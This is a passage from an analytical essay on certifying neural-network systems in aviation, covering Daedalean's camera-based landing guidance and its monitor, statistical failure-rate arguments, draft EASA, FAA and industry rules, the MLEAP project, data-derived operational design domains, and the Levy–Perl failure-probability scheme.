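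The monitor's miss rate is the share of network errors that it fails to catch, so developers need about 3,000 real network errors to test it properly. If the network is wrong on one approach in 1,000, collecting that many would take three million approaches, or 75,000 hours of flying at 90 seconds per approach. Developers are therefore likely to test the monitor on errors they produce artificially, and the miss rate then depends on which errors they choose.

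Suppose that low sun affects 1 landing in 100. In low sun, the network is wrong on 1 landing in 10, and the monitor misses 1 error in 10. In any other light, neither fails. The network's average failure rate is then 10⁻³. If developers test the monitor on artificial errors spread evenly over all landings, its average miss rate is also 10⁻³. Both measurements are correct, but multiplying them gives a rate of 10⁻⁶ missed errors per landing. The true rate is 10⁻⁴, 100 times higher, because all the network's real errors happen in low sun, where the monitor is weakest.

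Daedalean's monitor gives reason to expect this kind of dependence. It rejects an image when the ensemble's total uncertainty, which includes the disagreement among the four networks, is too high. All four have the same structure and learned from the same data, so a gap in the data affects them all. Their uncertainty estimates were generally too large on the validation images when the biased runway was excluded, which is the safe direction. In the earlier table, however, the estimates were far too small on unfamiliar runways, where the errors were largest. A monitor based on them would be least likely to reject images from the runways where it was most needed.

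The developers tested the monitor on real runways and on false detections they had collected in flight. At the chosen threshold, it accepted 96.4 per cent of the real runways, and 1.4 per cent of the images it accepted were false detections. The 1.4 per cent depends on the mix of images in the test. If false detections were ten times as common in operation, they would make up about 12 per cent of the accepted images. The monitor was off during the flight tests in Florida because it was not yet complete.

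A different kind of sensor, such as satellite navigation, is more likely to fail independently of the camera, because glare does not affect it and jamming does not affect the camera. A system that compared the two positions would catch most errors in either, but both may rely on the same runway database. A survey error in the runway's coordinates would cause errors in the satellite guidance, and an error in its width would cause errors in the camera system, as happened in Florida. If both came from the same faulty survey, the comparison might not reveal them.

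Checking the camera system against satellite position also conflicts with one of the project's aims, which was to find out whether the system could guide an aircraft when satellite navigation has failed. During such an outage the check is unavailable, so the third factor in the product becomes 1. The network and its monitor would then have to meet the target by themselves, unless the aircraft carried another independent sensor.

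An invented case shows how much is left for the other safeguards once an analyst has allowed for all these effects. Suppose that the landing system completes 3,000 independent approaches without a dangerous error, that no sampled condition is more than five times as frequent in operation, and that one landing in 1,000 falls in conditions no test has covered. The rate of wrong guidance is then at most

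5 × 10⁻³ ÷ 5 + 4 × 10⁻³ + 10⁻³ = 6 × 10⁻³ per landing.

For an autonomous aircraft, the monitor and the other sensors together could miss no more than one error in six million, which no test could establish. For a system that advises a pilot, the limit for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵, so the monitor and sensors could miss up to one error in 600. A test in which they caught all of about 1,800 representative errors would be enough to show this.

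The easier target depends on the pilot's response, as it did for the 737 MAX. Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance as major because they assume that a pilot in daylight will look out of the window, notice the error and correct the approach. On the evening flight in Florida, the pilots could see the runway when the system could not detect it, which supports the assumption for missing guidance. Guidance that is wrong by a degree or so is harder to notice, and the flight tests did not measure how often pilots would notice it.

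## Draft European and industry rules for machine learning

Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet adopted general rules for certifying a neural network like the one in Daedalean's landing system. Europe has the more detailed drafts. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that it was planned for 2026.

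Until there are rules, applicants can use EASA's concept paper on AI. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 for comment in June. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI based on explicit symbols and rules, and systems that operate with no human present. EASA still calls the draft "Proposed Issue 3" on its page for the concept paper.

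Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The FAA settles new questions with one applicant at a time, in a document called an issue paper. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an early case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace (Cofer's employer) that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a function at assurance level D, where an error has only minor effects. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours this gradual approach, starting with models that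 do not change in service. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject.

### Learning assurance, step by step

Reviewers cannot trace a neural network's parameters to requirements the way they trace lines of code. Checking that the tests have run every part of the network does not help either, because every input passes through all of it, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. EASA therefore adds learning assurance, a process for finding and correcting errors in the data and training.

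The process starts with the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will work. From this, the developer derives the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning constituent. The constituent is one or more trained models and their data processing, assured as a single unit. An ODD lists parameters and their ranges, and ideally how they depend on each other, such as how landing speed depends on the weather. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving little guidance on how to derive the ODD from the operational domain.

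The draft rules also require data to be complete, meaning that they cover the whole ODD, and representative, meaning that conditions occur in the same proportions as in operation. One image from every kind of runway and weather would be complete but not representative. A year of images from one airline might represent that airline well and still contain no snow. Developers must also check the labels, record where the data came from and keep the training, validation and test sets independent.

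Training takes place before the system enters service. The developer then verifies the model on the independent test data, checks that it remains stable under small disturbances to the input, and shows that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one that was trained. EASA also wants evidence that the tests cover the whole ODD. Developers can provide this by dividing the ODD into small boxes, as the DLR researchers did for collision avoidance.

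After approval, the operator or manufacturer monitors the system. According to EASA statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. They may retrain the model only outside operation and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

| Step | What it does to the sampling measure |
|---|---|
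| Operational domain | Sets the outer limits of the conditions |
| Operational design domain | Narrows those limits for the model; fixes the distribution only if the developer also records how common each condition is |
| Check for completeness | Finds conditions that the data lack |
| Check for representativeness | Compares proportions in the data with those in operation, if anyone knows the latter |
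| Training | May deliberately use other proportions |
| Verification | Averages the error rate over the test data |
| Monitoring in service | Can reveal that real conditions differ from the assumed ones |

The second row is the weak point because an ODD that requires "at least 4 km of visibility" is the same for an airline in a desert and one on a foggy coast, although the range of visibility in which they usually land within that limit is very different.

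The monitoring in the draft rules goes further than what the rules in the earlier cases require. Manufacturers of fuel tank inerting systems have to report component failures but not the temperatures their fleets encounter. A landing system could record how often the sun was low and ahead of the aircraft. Recording how often the network was wrong would be harder, because nobody marks the runway in the images by hand during an airline flight.

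### Nothing above level C

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, describes Draft 7 of the industry standard. The draft covers only supervised models, which learn from examples with correct answers, and only if they do not change in service. Developers may not use it above assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure would be major, so it excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It could cover a landing system that advises a pilot, but not one that steers an aircraft with no pilot.

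The committee says the limit "guards against novelty uncertainties". EASA has set the same limit for its first approvals, and Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance methods. Statistics provide another argument for stopping at level C. Supporting the maximum failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition takes about 300,000 hours of representative operation without a failure, while supporting the limit for a hazardous condition would take 30 million hours.

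The limit depends on accurate severity classification. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as major because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. Under the same assumption, a neural network doing that job would have been eligible under Draft 7. The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report.

The limit may also be less strict than it looks. Existing guidance lets a level C channel with a level A monitor count as a level A system. EASA does not allow developers to treat a network less strictly just because it is part of a larger system, but a network with a conventional monitor might still qualify if the safety assessment had assigned the network to level C from the start. Most of the safety argument would then depend on the monitor.

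The draft may have changed since. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a later issue.

### Do the drafts require an error rate?

In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants for numbers but lets them propose the values. An applicant chooses suitable performance measures and tests the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions. Under objective LM-04, applicants would also provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which show how much worse the model might do on new inputs, and support them with varied tests and theoretical analysis.

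The industry committee also leaves the required performance to be set by the system's requirements. An applicant would therefore have to derive an error rate for the model from the permitted rate of a failure condition, as Pai did for no-entry signs.

The presentation of Draft 7 treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This resembles DO-178C, which assigns no failure rate to software. But the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which assumes that a qualified model will sometimes be wrong. These descriptions are consistent if "correct" means that the model's error rate is within its requirement. The model then needs a measured error rate, which ordinary software at the same level does not.

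### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find out how applicants could meet its objectives. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis finished the project in May 2024. It tried methods on a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, one that finds damage in photographs of aircraft, and the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu.

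The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. None of the tools it tested could isolate even a few of them, and all the results needed expert interpretation. One basic reason it gives is that an objective judgement requires knowing the true range and distribution of what the system will encounter. If developers knew that distribution, they would already have the sampling measure.

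The consortium also found that representative data can be poor training data, because a model needs to see many examples of rare conditions to learn them. Suppose that the sun is low on 1 per cent of landings, and that a network fails on 10 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. Its true failure rate is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2 per cent.

If the developers raise the share of low-sun landings to 30 per cent in all their data, including the test set, they will measure

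0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 0.1% ≈ 3.1 per cent,

about fifteen times too high. Weighting the results, as analysts do for simulated encounters, would correct the figure, but only if someone knows that the true share is 1 per cent. If the test set contained too few low-sun landings, the measured rate would be too low instead.

The generalisation bounds were precise enough to be useful for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep networks, which have many layers and are used for most image recognition. On some measures of complexity, networks that generalised worse even scored better.

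An applicant with a deep network can still meet the numerical part of LM-04 by testing on enough independent images, since Hoeffding's inequality holds for any network. But the result then depends entirely on the claim that the test images come from the same distribution as those seen in operation, and the consortium could not find a tool to check that claim.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

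*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the ODD from recordings instead of expert judgement. Experts can often give the range of each parameter but find it hard to specify which combinations occur. The paper comes from the DLR group that developed the safety nets for collision avoidance.

In the new method, every recorded condition becomes an anchor point. A bell-shaped function gives each possible condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at anchor i and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores of all N anchors as

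α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 from two nearby anchors, and almost nothing from the rest, has a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. The developers set the threshold using recordings they held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine conditions. If they also have examples of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby functions until it excludes all of those examples.

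The resulting ODD follows the shape of the data more closely than a simple set of ranges would. The same recordings, in any order, always give the same ODD, which suits certification. The ODD could serve as a monitor that withholds guidance when the aircraft leaves the conditions it covers.

However, the method merges near-identical recordings before it places the anchors. It stores a count of them, but the count does not affect the ODD, so a condition that the fleet met once has the same influence as one that it met 10,000 times. The ODD is a region of conditions without their frequencies, so it cannot supply the weights for a failure rate. The stored counts could supply those weights if the recorded flights were representative.

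### Objections from pilots and manufacturers

Pilots and manufacturers both want machine learning to meet the same standard as other aircraft systems, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA rejected "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or trace, in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. Taken literally, this rules out most neural networks. EASA's guidance instead requires as much explanation as each user or engineer needs, with extra safety measures where full insight is impossible. EASA also says it is limiting how critical the first systems may be and banning learning in operation.

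That reply limits the damage an opaque system can do, but does not fully address another of the pilots' concerns, that a system might leave its ODD and give a made-up answer without warning the crew. The pilots want AI to offer options with its level of confidence and leave the choice to them. A displayed confidence level helps only if it is accurate, and Daedalean's network was most overconfident on runways it had never seen, where a pilot would most need the warning.

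The pilots also object to regulators promoting "trust" in AI as a kind of branding, though the two sides disagree less than the wording suggests. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American companies, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that authorities should regulate the system rather than the model, should not demand more of machine learning than of conventional systems with the same risk, and should write new rules only to fill genuine gaps. It considers current certification largely suitable for models that do not change in service.

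The objection has some merit, since a network at level C would need a measured error rate and a conventional program does not. But reviewers can trace the conventional program's design to its requirements, so the network would have to provide different evidence, not necessarily a lower failure rate. In 2021 the joint standards committee, which includes manufacturers, identified the loss of that traceability in machine learning as a gap.

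The association also says that bias and discrimination are outside the remit of aviation safety regulators. But EASA has little choice about addressing them, because it has to implement the AI Act. Statistical bias, such as a data set with no desert runways, is also plainly a safety matter.

### A proposal to certify all AI by failure probability

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes applying aviation's approach to AI in general. Levy and Perl observe that the AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk but don't specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. In their scheme, a public authority sets a maximum failure probability δ and the range of inputs over which it applies. The developer then has to show statistically that the system's failure probability stays below δ.

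The second stage uses two existing tools. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many small random changes to it. For each version, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It transforms these values if necessary, fits a bell curve to them, and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

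The best argument for the scheme is that it separates the political decision about how much risk to accept from the technical work of measuring it. The authority has to state the accepted risk publicly, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test without seeing inside it. On small ACAS Xu networks, where exact counts were possible but took hours, RoMA produced estimates within 1 per cent of the true values in under 16 minutes. Levy and Perl also divide the total risk among conditions such as glare and scratched lenses, weighting each by how often it occurs, which is the same weighted average used to calculate an aircraft system's failure rate.

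The scheme has problems in its application to automatic emergency braking in cars, where δ is set at 10⁻⁹ per hour. At 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's margin alone would require more than 2 × 10¹⁸ images. The test also gives a probability per altered image, not per hour. At ten images per second with independent errors, 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Agreement within 1 per cent is no evidence of accuracy at that scale, and the fitted bell curve has the same weakness as one fitted to simulated touchdowns.

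A more basic problem is that gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. If a network missed one pedestrian in 100 in unaltered images, those misses would not be counted. The result measures how well correct answers withstand small disturbances, which is only part of a failure rate.

Levy and Perl acknowledge limits, including the assumption of a bell curve, the quality of the sampling and changes in operating conditions. They present the braking example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. They also don't report how often glare or scratches occur, so the sampling measure is still missing.

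They are wrong to take DO-178, the aviation software standard, as proof that highly complex systems can be verified against a number. They write that its assurances derive from system-level requirements such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control, but that limit applies to a failure condition of the aircraft. The system-level analysis gives the software an assurance level, and DO-178C attaches no failure probability to that level.

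Aviation therefore offers a precedent for calculating the failure rates of hardware, but not for certifying complex software by a measured rate. Aviation's numerical limit also doesn't transfer easily to other industries, because it comes from the accident record of airliners. A regulator of car brakes would have to start from road accidents and could arrive at a very different limit.
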